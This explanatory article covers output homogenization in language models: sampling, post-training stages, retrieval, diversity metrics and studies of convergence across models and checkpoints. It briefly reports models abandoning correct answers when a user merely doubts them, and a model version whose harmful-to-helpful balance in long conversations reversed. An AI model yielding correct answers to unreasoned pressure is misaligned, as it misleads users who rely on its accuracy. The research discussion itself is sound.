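# How fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and retrieval shape the narratives a language model settles on

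## What does it mean for a language model to settle on a narrative?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to write stories, find a turn of phrase and look up what happened in the world. When many people ask one model for the same thing, its answers are often more alike than those of the same number of human writers would be. A narrative here is a storyline, a recurring image or an account of events that a model repeats across separate outputs. It can come from the text the model learned from, the further training that turned the model into an assistant, or documents that the software gives the model when it answers.

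Suppose 100 people each open a new conversation with the same model and type "Write a short story about a river town". Seventy get a story about a ferryman who finds a letter in a bottle, though no programmer wrote the ferryman into the model. Twenty get a story about a miller's daughter who leaves for the city, and the last ten get ten unrelated plots.

### How a model arrives at a story

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a model given the words "The study found that" might put 8% on "participants", 6% on "women", 5% on "men", and ever smaller amounts on thousands of other tokens. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This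 repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

A setting called temperature controls how far the draw may depart from the likeliest token. If a token has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ its probability is $p_i^{1/T}$, divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Say the river story has reached "The old man was a", and only three continuations have any real chance:

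| Temperature | "ferryman" | "miller" | "teacher" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 52% | 28% | 20% |

Near temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so in principle all 100 people receive the same story word for word. Raising the temperature makes the choices more varied, but it only rescales the probabilities the model already assigns. If the model had put 99% on "ferryman", a temperature of 2 would still leave that word at about 88%.

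Each token a model samples changes the probabilities of the tokens after it. Once a ferryman appears, a river crossing becomes more likely, and perhaps a letter does too. The probability of a whole story is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so any exact 500-word text is extremely unlikely, and two users will almost never get the same one. But a very large number of different texts tell of a ferryman who finds a letter, and their probabilities can add up to 70%. A model has settled on a narrative when that much of the probability falls on texts that tell the same story.

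A model can produce a narrative without having settled on it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives the chance that a text of probability $p$ turns up at least once in $n$ independent tries as $1-(1-p)^n$. A plot with a 1% chance of appearing in any one story will therefore appear at least once in 100 independent stories about 63% of the time, but a 1% chance is too low to say the model has settled on that plot.

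Settling on a narrative also differs from reading out a stored script. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to an actor in improvised theatre and illustrates the point with the game of 20 questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. Until it replied, any object compatible with the conversation was still possible, and the chatbot had not chosen one. Likewise, the model has not settled on the ferryman until it generates the token that names him.

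Models do memorize some passages of their training text, and "stored script" is a reasonable description of those passages. Models may also prepare internally for later tokens, even though they produce one token at a time. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of such implicit planning, for rhymes and for answers to questions, in 23 open models. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found less of it. Its experiments altered a model's internal state at the line break before the last line of a verse, to push the model towards a chosen rhyme word. In one model, Gemma, that word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end of the line did not change. How far ahead models prepare is unsettled, but the account of narratives as regions of probability holds either way.

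### Weights and context

The probabilities depend only on the model's weights and its context. The weights are the billions of numbers inside the network. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed while the model answers. The context is the text the model is processing at that moment, which includes instructions, the user's request, any documents, and the answer so far. A change to the weights affects every user of the model, while a change to the context lasts as long as that text is present.

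*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage of training for a family of fully open models, and the sequence is typical. In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from the web, and predicts each next token. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. A shorter run on 100 billion tokens then improves the model's mathematics, coding and general knowledge. This produces a base model, which continues text of any kind and has not been trained as an assistant.

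Everything after that is post-training, which also changes the weights. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers to example requests. If ferrymen are common in the examples, they become more probable in the outputs. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, one marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers instead of copying examples. A rule, a checker or a second model trained on human judgments gives each answer a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often add a KL penalty, a term that penalizes divergence from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in the Olmo 3 family,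 pretraining and its follow-up runs took about 47 days and post-training took about 9 days.

Post-training can sharpen a model's probabilities so much that raising the temperature hardly makes its stories more varied. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, tested this on successive training stages of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. An automatic judge was given one story and decided which of two others was closer to it in plot. When one of the two came from the same model as the first story, the judge picked it 99.2% of the time for the SFT stage at temperature 0.2, and 76.9% of the time at temperature 1. For the stages after preference tuning and after RL, the rate hardly changed with temperature.

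Retrieval changes only the context. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches for documents relevant to a question and adds them to the context before the model answers. Without these documents, the model has only its trained knowledge, which is what it can produce from its weights. Shanahan and colleagues describe a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. When asked for the current champions, it names France, which won in 2018. Adding a report of the 2022 final to the context can make "Argentina" the most likely answer without changing any weights, but the model goes back to answering "France" if the report is removed.

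Developers can also use documents to implant a factual account in a model's weights. In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), they train the model on many generated texts that all treat a chosen claim as true. Retrieval can make answers uniform without any training. If 100 people ask about an obscure event and the search returns the same page to each, they will probably read the same account. The risk is greatest in a data void, a topic on which reliable sources are so few that poor ones dominate the search results.

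### Stories, images and accounts of fact

The ferryman's story is an invented plot, and a reader, or a program standing in for one, has to judge whether two such plots are the same. Recurring images are smaller and easier to count. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, repeatedly asked three models for a metaphor involving time, and rivers kept recurring in the answers. Character names are the easiest to count. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, found that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories had a 7.3% chance of sharing a first name, on average across 20 models.

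One way to obtain an effective number is to divide 1 by such a chance. The result is the number of equally common alternatives that would be as varied as the model's output. A chance of 7.3% corresponds to about 14 equally common names. For the 100 river stories, the chance that two share a plot is roughly $0.7^2 + 0.2^2$, or 53%, so the effective number of plots is just under two, although twelve different plots occur. For longer texts, researchers more often measure semantic diversity, which is how much repeated outputs differ in meaning. They usually convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compute the distances between the lists.

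Factual accounts need a different test, because they can be wrong. If 100 people ask when the river town's bridge collapsed, they should all get the same year, and a model that varied the year for the sake of variety would misinform people. The same uniformity in the 100 stories is a loss, because the request left nearly everything open and the model filled it in the same way each time. Jain and colleagues include this difference in their list of eight kinds of task. At one end are questions with a single correct answer, which should get no variation. For a mathematics problem, the method may vary but the solution should stay the same, and in creative writing the plot, setting and tone should all be free to vary.

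Encyclopedia questions fall in between. "Why is Isaac Newton famous?" has several well-documented answers, so a model can be accurate every time while always choosing the same emphasis. In history and politics, people often disagree about what to emphasize. A consistent account can also be false, since the model that wrongly names France as champions may do so 100 times out of 100.

The harmful kind of sameness is called mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few possibilities when many would be acceptable. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* points out that post-training often improves the typical single answer, and the lost variety shows only across a whole collection. The loss is easy to miss because each of the seventy people who got a ferryman may be quite happy with that answer.

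### Four senses in which a narrative can be stable

In the plainest sense, which the river example uses, a model settles on a narrative when repeated samples from the same prompt produce similar stories. Measuring this requires a human baseline, since people given the same prompt will also overlap somewhat. D K and Hatzel provide one using 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum. They compared stories by ten models and human authors. For most of the larger models, the judging method found two stories by the same model closer to each other than to a competing story in 80% to 90% of comparisons. The figure for two human stories was 30.8%.

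A model may settle on the same narrative under repeated sampling and still change it when the request is reworded. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, asked 13 models factual and mathematical questions in several wordings with the same meaning. They removed the randomness from sampling so that any differences would come from the wording. Average accuracy typically changed by 5 points or less, but up to 23% of questions changed between right and wrong, and in the worst case 47% of the sets of rewordings drew conflicting answers. The models were mostly small or, by late 2026, old, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems. Stories can be much less sensitive to wording. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, used five wordings of a bare request for a story, and a lighthouse appeared in about half of the 20,000 results.

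Another sense of stability is whether a model keeps its answer when a user doubts it without giving a reason. This depends on how the user words the challenge. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tested two challenges on 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. After "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 of its 133 correct answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned only 9 of 131. After "You are wrong!", GPT-5.2 abandoned 30 and Claude 93.

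A model should sometimes change its answer when challenged, because some first answers are wrong. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) therefore measures two rates: $k$, the share of right answers that a model abandons under challenge, and $c$, the share of wrong answers that it corrects. If $a$ is the accuracy before the challenge, accuracy changes by $(1-a)c - ak$. For the small open model Qwen3-4B, with room for a full reply, $a$ was 66%, $c$ was 43.2% and $k$ was 13.6%, so accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. When Lee limited replies to 96 tokens, $c$ fell to 12.3% and the gain disappeared. Another model, given no room to reason, never changed an answer, so a test that counted only abandoned right answers would have given it a perfect score.

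The last sense concerns successive versions of a model, where a narrative that looks fixed in one version can disappear in the next. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) had 20 models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 82% of a sample as worth accepting, while Opus 5.5, released in September, accepted only 12% of the same sample. Running either version a second time changed the verdict on only one paper, so each was almost perfectly stable over repeated sampling. On a further set of 57 papers, the two versions' acceptance rates were 44 points apart, but they still ranked the papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73.

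Users may not learn that a model's version has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

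## How is convergence measured, and how strong is the evidence for it?

Convergence is the tendency of outputs to resemble one another. A reader can look for it in 100 river-town stories by counting the ferrymen by hand, but studies of convergence cover thousands of texts or more, so they need a numerical score. They also need a baseline, because any two answers to the same question have a good deal in common, whoever wrote them. Much of the dispute over the evidence is about which baseline is right.

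### Similarity scores and effective numbers

The usual score compares embeddings, the lists of numbers (or vectors) that stand for texts. The program that produces them, an embedding model, learns to give texts on related subjects vectors that point in similar directions. For two vectors $a$ and $b$, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors for two texts point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers measure how much a model repeats itself on a prompt by averaging the similarity over all pairs of its answers (1,225 pairs for 50 answers). This works for any kind of text and needs no human reader, but a score is high or low only by comparison with other pairs of texts. A similarity of 0.8, for example, does not mean that two texts share 80% of their content.

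Another approach is to sort the outputs into kinds, such as plots or metaphors, and work from the share of each kind. The previous section obtained an effective number by dividing 1 by the chance that two outputs match. A more common formula uses Shannon entropy, a measure of how hard it is to predict which kind comes next. If kind $i$ has share $p_i$, the effective number is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

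Suppose 80% of a model's metaphors compare time to a river, 10% to a thief and 10% to a weaver. The entropy is $-(0.8\ln 0.8+0.1\ln 0.1+0.1\ln 0.1)$, or about 0.64, and $e^{0.64}$ is about 1.9. So although the output contains three metaphors, it is slightly less varied than an even choice between two.

The earlier formula gives only 1.5 for these shares because it squares them, which makes rare kinds count for almost nothing. For the 100 river-town stories the two formulas give 1.9 and 2.8, so effective numbers are comparable only when they come from the same formula. Very different distributions can also have similar effective numbers. An even split between two metaphors gives 2.0, close to the 1.9 for one favourite and two rarities, and only the

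favourite's share distinguishes the two cases. The effective number also depends on how the metaphors are sorted. An analyst who files "ocean" and "tide" under "river" will get a lower number.

*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) applied the same formula to emotion ratings on a scale from 1 to 6. People spread their answers over more of the scale than models did in every category of emotion.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

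The most prominent evidence for convergence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, October 2025). They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as "Name one meaning of life" and "Write a metaphor involving time". They put 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and focused on 25 of those models. Each model answered each request 50 times at temperature 1, with a common setting that excludes the least likely tokens.

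They first measured how much each model repeats itself. Each model answered each prompt 50 times, and in 79% of these model-prompt pairs, the average similarity between answers exceeded 0.8. The full results include many smaller models, which repeated themselves less. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o exceeded 0.8 on 87 of the 100 prompts, while Qwen1.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, did so on 23.

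Rewording the request made little difference to how similar the answers were. Jiang and colleagues wrote four paraphrases for each of 30 prompts and ran them on 42 models. The average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to different wordings. Answers were also only slightly more varied on more open-ended prompts. The average similarity was 0.800 on prompts for which at least one human judge thought more than 20 reasonable answers existed, compared with 0.837 on the rest.

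More surprisingly, different models also gave similar answers, with average similarity between two models ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. For each prompt, Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 25 models' 1,250 answers and picked out the 50 most alike. Those 50 came from about eight models on average, rather than the one model expected if each had its own style.

The main example in "Artificial Hivemind" is a request for a metaphor about time. When plotted on a plane, the answers from all 25 models formed two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

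### Two clusters or one favourite?

A reanalysis by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, disputes this. They collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 15 mostly newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They also obtained 2,150 answers from the original authors, produced by 43 open models (a different selection from the 25 in the plot).

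A flat plot of embeddings shows only the two directions in which the texts vary most. Those directions accounted for between 25% and 41% of the variation in the new data, depending on the topic and the embedding model, and less than 20% in the original data, so two groups on the plot could be many groups in the full space. Schaeffer and colleagues ran three clustering methods on fuller versions of the embeddings, and all three found more than two clusters in both sets of answers. This is the weaker part of their case, because the counts depend heavily on the method and its settings. On the original answers, the three methods found 42, 5 and 4 clusters. On random subsets of 750 answers, two of the methods found between one and three clusters.

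A more direct method is to identify what each answer compares time to. The language model Claude Fable 5 read every response and listed its comparisons, working from a handful of examples that the researchers had labelled. A separate run of the model, which saw only the text, relabelled 100 responses from each set. The two runs agreed on whether a river was present in all 100 responses from the first set and 98 from the second.

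| What time is compared to | 15 newer models, 750 answers | 43 open models, 2,150 answers |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Next most common | Sculptor, 18.4% | Thief, 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| Effective number, all comparisons | 6.2 | 7.1 |

The percentages in the first column add up to more than 100 because some answers contain several metaphors. Both sets have one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rare ones, and the weaver is a minor part of that tail. So Jiang and colleagues misdescribed the shape of the distribution, but their data show an even stronger favourite than the new data do.

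An effective number of six or seven suggests more variety than most users would notice, because much of it comes from a few models that list many metaphors. In the new data, five of the 15 models wrote all 132 of the answers that listed several metaphors, out of 750 answers in total, and 26 of the 37 images appeared only in those lists. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, the river's share rose to 85.1% and the effective number fell to 1.86. In the original data, one model that brainstormed at length supplied over a third of all the comparisons, and without it the effective number was 2.05.

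Still, the single-metaphor answers contained 11 different images, so the models as a group still produce alternatives. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this matters for the remedy, because changing the prompt can draw on alternatives that a model already produces, and they report that rewording the request did raise measured variety. They did not check whether each model produces the less common images. A pool of 15 models could produce a dozen images even if some of those models only ever used the river metaphor.

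Metaphors about time also vary unusually little. Schaeffer and colleagues chose 12 topics before collecting any data and asked for metaphors about each. Within a single model, answers about time were the most alike, with an average similarity of 0.854, and answers about food were the least alike, at 0.741. They also had Claude Fable 5 assign one main idea to each of 100 answers per topic. The most common idea accounted for about 70% of answers about change and 68% of those about time, but only 23% of those about nature. It accounted for less than 30% on six of the 12 topics. A dominant idea is therefore common but not universal, and the river metaphor for time is close to the most extreme case.

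The newer models were no more varied than the older ones by the original measure. Their average within-model similarity across all 12 topics was 0.805, in line with what Jiang and colleagues had reported.

### How alike are two different ideas?

Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with the similarity between answers to different prompts, which was about 0.1 to 0.2. A score of 0.8 looks extraordinary next to that baseline, but the comparison cannot show whether a model gives too little variety or is just following the prompt. A blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about atmospheric oxygen, for example, have neither topic nor vocabulary in common, so any writer who stays on the subject will produce answers to a single prompt that are far more alike.

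Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter baseline from the original study's data. They took answers to the same prompt and kept only pairs that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. When they used clustering to tell ideas apart, on 50 prompts, the median similarity of these pairs was 0.72, and 32% scored above 0.8. When they used labels from Claude Fable 5, on 15 prompts, the median was 0.70, and 20% scored above 0.8. So two answers can score above 0.8 even if they share only their topic and manner.

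An effect remained after this correction. In the original study, 61.2% of same-prompt pairs from one model exceeded 0.8, even with sampling meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 times the rate for pairs with different ideas by the first method and 3.1 times by the second. Some excess is inevitable because some ordinary same-prompt pairs share an idea, as some pairs of human answers would. The factor of two or three therefore shows that models repeat ideas, but not that they do so more than human writers.

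The baseline also has a weakness, because language models wrote all the answers in it. If models write about a given topic in a similar way, their answers score as more similar even when the ideas differ, and correcting for the baseline then removes some of the convergence that the corrected score should include.

Eight models contributed to the 50 most similar answers. If answers carried no trace of the model that wrote them, those 50 would resemble a random draw from the 1,250. A given model would be missing from such a draw about 12.5% of the time, so the expected number of models would be $25\times 0.875$, or about 22. Eight is therefore closer to full separation between models than to full mixing, but nobody knows what the number would be for 25 really different writers.

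### What similarity scores leave out

Even with a good baseline, cosine similarity is only a rough guide to whether two texts express the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues tested it on pairs of texts that Claude Fable 5 had already sorted by whether they shared an idea. A pair that shared an idea had a higher cosine similarity than a pair that did not about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

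Human judgments also suggest that embedding similarity is an imperfect measure of convergence. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people rate 90 pairs of model answers for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning, where 1 is perfect agreement. A method that matched the texts sentence by sentence reached 0.61. For form (length, layout and the use of lists), the correlation of embedding similarity was 0.14, too weak to distinguish from chance. One pair had an embedding similarity (cosine) of 0.852, but the raters gave it 2 out of 5 for overall similarity.

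How alike different models appear depends on what is measured. Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models on 25 measures, using a scale on which 1 means that answers from two models are as similar as two answers from the same model, and 0 means that they are no more similar than randomly chosen answers. Embedding similarity scored 0.905, the highest of the 25, while overlap in exact wording scored 0.34 and the stock phrases that open answers scored 0.12. The models made similar points in recognisably different ways, and a study that used only embeddings would have missed the differences.

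The same measures suggest that the two parts of the hivemind claim are changing in opposite directions. Between 2024 and 2026, answers from the same model grew more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models grew less alike on 14 of 21. Most of this evidence comes from five families of open models, so it may not describe the largest commercial systems.

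Answers can be more similar to one another even when each covers more themes. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared answers by people and by language models to a survey question about how drone operators should handle personal data. The models' answers were more alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.535 against 0.347 for people's, but a typical model answer touched on four themes and a typical human answer on only one. The models tended to produce the same broad list, while people tended to make a single point in their own words. The models may therefore seem broader to a reader who sees one answer and narrower to a reader who sees a hundred.

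### Would people vary more?

Neither the original study nor the reanalysis included answers written by people. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared model and human answers to general requests. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages from a public collection, with about three volunteer-written answers per prompt, and had 23 open models answer every prompt 50 times. The average similarity was 0.857 for two answers from one model, 0.750 for answers from two different models and 0.657 for answers from two different people.

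The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, since one person can't answer the same question 50 times without remembering earlier answers. The gap between the two groups is 0.093, and it appeared in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, where the human answers were closer together. Some of the apparent variety in the smallest models' answers was incoherent text in languages they handled badly.

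The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, so length could affect the comparison. Davey and colleagues checked this for the gap between one model and different people by cutting every text to 500 characters and by counting shared four-character strings instead of using embeddings. The gap hardly changed. They did not repeat these checks for the comparison between different models, which is the fairest one.

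Their human figure is also relevant to the stricter baseline. Using the same embedding model as Schaeffer and colleagues, they found an average similarity of 0.657 between pairs of human answers, whether or not their ideas differed. Pairs of model answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The prompts differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the suspicion that a shared writing style makes even the models' different ideas look alike.

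D K and Hatzel compared the plots of invented stories using human judgments as well as automatic ones. Readers in India and Nigeria made 100 of the comparisons, choosing which of two stories was closer to a third. When the third story was by a model, readers chose a story by a different model over a human one 91% of the time. When the third story was by a person, they still chose a model's story over another person's in 73% of judgments, although only 11 sets were of this kind. One possible explanation for both results is that human stories vary widely and model stories cluster near the middle of that range. A typical human story would then be closer to the cluster than to another human story, and each model story could seem quite ordinary by itself.

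Models also converge on standard creativity tests. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett found that model answers were much more similar to one another than human answers were, even after allowing for differences in how the answers were structured. But in at least one study, *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), elaborate prompts built around invented author biographies produced texts that varied more within a genre, on average, than human texts. The gap between models and people therefore depends on the prompt, and it is best documented for short, plain prompts.

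The models strongly favour one metaphor for time, but there is still no reliable human comparison to show whether people would vary more. People have likened time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that answers "river" four times out of five might be exaggerating a human habit or merely reproducing it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small pilot on three prompts, but they set the results aside because they suspected that language models had written most of the supposedly human answers.

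## Which stage of training narrows a model's outputs most?

Every assistant model has a base model to compare it with, which is easier than recruiting human writers as a baseline. Some developers also publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after each stage of post-training. Researchers can give each checkpoint the same request many times and see at which stage the answers begin to resemble one another. The most detailed study so far found that most of the loss of variety occurred during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), whereas earlier studies attributed it to preference tuning or the reward step. The findings differ partly because the models were trained on different data and partly because the studies measured variety differently.

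### Three routes from one base model

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. These include the base model and checkpoints from three training routes, called Think, Instruct and RL-Zero.

Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples, with most of the answers written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. According to Ettinger and colleagues, general chat prompts made up only about 4% of the set, and DeepSeek-R1 alone wrote the answers to them. Think models therefore learned to handle everyday requests largely from one model's answers. The DPO stage used about 200,000 pairs, in which the better answer always came from Qwen3 32B and the worse one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The RL stage used about 105,000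 prompts, mostly with answers that a program can check, and had no KL penalty.

Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT stage used about 2.2 million examples without written reasoning. These examples came from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. For DPO, the developers added multi-turn conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged. They used the same RL method as for Think.

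RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies RL directly to the base model. Its six versions differ in what earns a reward (mathematics, code, following instructions, or a general mixture) and in how long training ran.

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6, on 15 tasks ranging from arithmetic to fiction. After removing any written reasoning, they measured semantic diversity as the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. The changes in each row add up to the total loss, apart from rounding.

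| Task | Route | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| | Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| | RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |
| Stories | Think | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% |
| | Instruct | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
| | RL-Zero | none | none | 0 | 100% |
| Contested values | Think | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22% |
| | Instruct | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |
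| | RL-Zero | none | none | −5 | 95% |

### Reading the Instruct and RL-Zero figures

Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. That checkpoint had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. The −38 in the table compares the end of Instruct's SFT stage with the base model, so it doesn't show that the stage itself raised diversity, from 38% of the base level to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this rise to the broader data, though they note that any retraining of a collapsed model might have had a similar effect. Nobody has trained the base model directly on Instruct's SFT data, so the effect of doing so is unknown.

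DPO then removed much of the diversity that Instruct had regained. On six of the 15 tasks, DPO reduced Instruct's diversity by more than the figure given for SFT. In summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the average distance between answers was 0.083 at the Think SFT checkpoint, 0.223 after Instruct's SFT and 0.075 after its DPO. But an automatic judge preferred Instruct's summaries to the reference summaries 20% of the time after SFT and 95% of the time after DPO, so some of the variety that DPO removed came from bad summaries.

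Both routes ended with about a third of the original diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determine when diversity reaches this level and how sharply it falls, but not the level itself. The evidence for this is weak because Instruct was trained from Think's SFT checkpoint, so the two routes are not independent.

RL-Zero kept its variety but gained much less in quality. The RL-Zero versions solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, against 93% for the final Think model. An automatic judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, as it would if training had made no difference. So RL-Zero's result shows that RL can preserve variety when the reward has little to do with the task, but not what happens when people or a model of their preferences score the stories. When the reward did bear on the task, RL could narrow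 a model sharply. On the same mathematics problems, RL reduced the Instruct model's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity.

### What the models lost

The fiction task used story requests from a Reddit writing forum. Karouzos and colleagues calculated an effective number for each set of 16 stories by applying the entropy formula to the pattern of similarities between their embeddings, without first sorting the stories into plots. Sixteen identical stories would score 1, and sixteen unrelated ones would score 16. The base model scored 6.9, and the final Think and Instruct models both scored 2.6. The automatic judge preferred each final model's stories to the base model's about 97% of the time.

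On the fiction task, the stories became more alike in meaning even as their wording became more varied. A measure of distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting only repeated phrases would have made it seem that post-training increased the variety of the stories.

On prompts from PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with language models about values and controversial subjects, the effective number fell from 4.6 to 1.6. A separate program judged whether the sentences in one answer implied or contradicted those in another. By this measure, the final Think model's answers still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed, while the Instruct model's did not. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think was expressing different opinions or was incoherent,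 and their measures do not show which opinions disappeared.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the sameness, by giving the Think models an empty reasoning section so that they answered at once. For the final model, the average distance between stories rose only from 0.199 to 0.245, far below the base model's 0.540, and on contested values it barely changed. The narrowing on these two tasks is therefore in the weights. They conclude the same for all 15 tasks, but their scores for summaries of Reddit posts do not fit. The distance between those summaries doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, while quality fell.

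### Fewer errors or fewer ideas?

Training can reduce diversity by removing wrong answers or by narrowing the range of correct ones. Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring diversity again among the correct answers only.

How much of the lost variety was real narrowing depended on the task. For prompts with precise rules for the answer's format, 83% of the loss remained when only correct answers were counted. The share was 57% to 64% for mathematics, and 38% and under 10% for two sets of programming problems, where most of the lost variety had been faulty code. This check can't be applied to fiction, because stories aren't correct or incorrect.

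Results on a set of questions built around common misconceptions show how narrowing can harm factual accounts. The final Think model lost 79% of the base model's diversity on these questions without becoming more accurate. It answered 8.6% correctly, compared with 10.0% for the base model. For every model in the study, taking the most common of 16 answers gave a lower score than taking a single answer, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

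### The case against preference tuning

In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) had concluded instead that DPO was mainly responsible for the loss of diversity in OLMo and OLMo 2, two earlier models from the same developer, also with about 7 billion parameters. They took 53 story requests from the Reddit forum, each with 50 human-written stories, and generated 50 stories per request at every stage of training.

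That conclusion rests mostly on measures that pool the stories from all 53 requests. One of them, recall, estimates how much of the range of human stories a model covers. Each model story is the centre of a region in embedding space that extends to its third-nearest neighbour among the model's stories. Recall is based on the number of human stories that fall inside at least one region, and it dropped steeply at DPO. When Peeperkorn and colleagues instead measured how much the 50 stories for the same request differed from each other, both SFT and DPO reduced variety, and RL had little effect.

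The two kinds of measure can give different results. Suppose SFT makes a model tell the ferryman story to everyone who asks about a river town, in prose that an amateur might write. Variety among the responses to that request collapses, but the story still lies near some human ones. If DPO then gives all the model's stories the same polished style, they can all move away from the human stories, which lowers recall even though the plots were already fixed.

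A difference in the prompts probably also hid some of SFT's effect. Base models asked for a story often produce repetitive text or something that is not a story. Peeperkorn and colleagues therefore started each of the 50 outputs with the first 20 tokens of a different human story. Those openings add some variety to the outputs of any model that follows them. In the Olmo 3 results, failed stories may account for part of the base model's high score, which would exaggerate SFT's effect.

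A later study of one of the same models, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, supports the view that SFT narrows outputs most. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) used a separate base model to score how hard the last of ten answers to a prompt is to predict from the nine before it. The score is lower when the answers are alike, and also when they make little sense. On general instructions, it fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RL. SFT removed about 32% of the original score and DPO about 9%. On prompts chosen to invite varied answers, the losses were about 23% and 12%. Since the model is the same, the disagreement with Peeperkorn and colleagues must come from the tasks, the prompts or the measures.

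Researchers also cite *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) as evidence that reward-based training narrows a model's outputs. The paper's own summary is more cautious. It distinguishes the spread of a model's probabilities for the next token from the variety of its finished texts, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. A model can spread its probability over many possible tokens at each step and still produce texts that all tell the same story.

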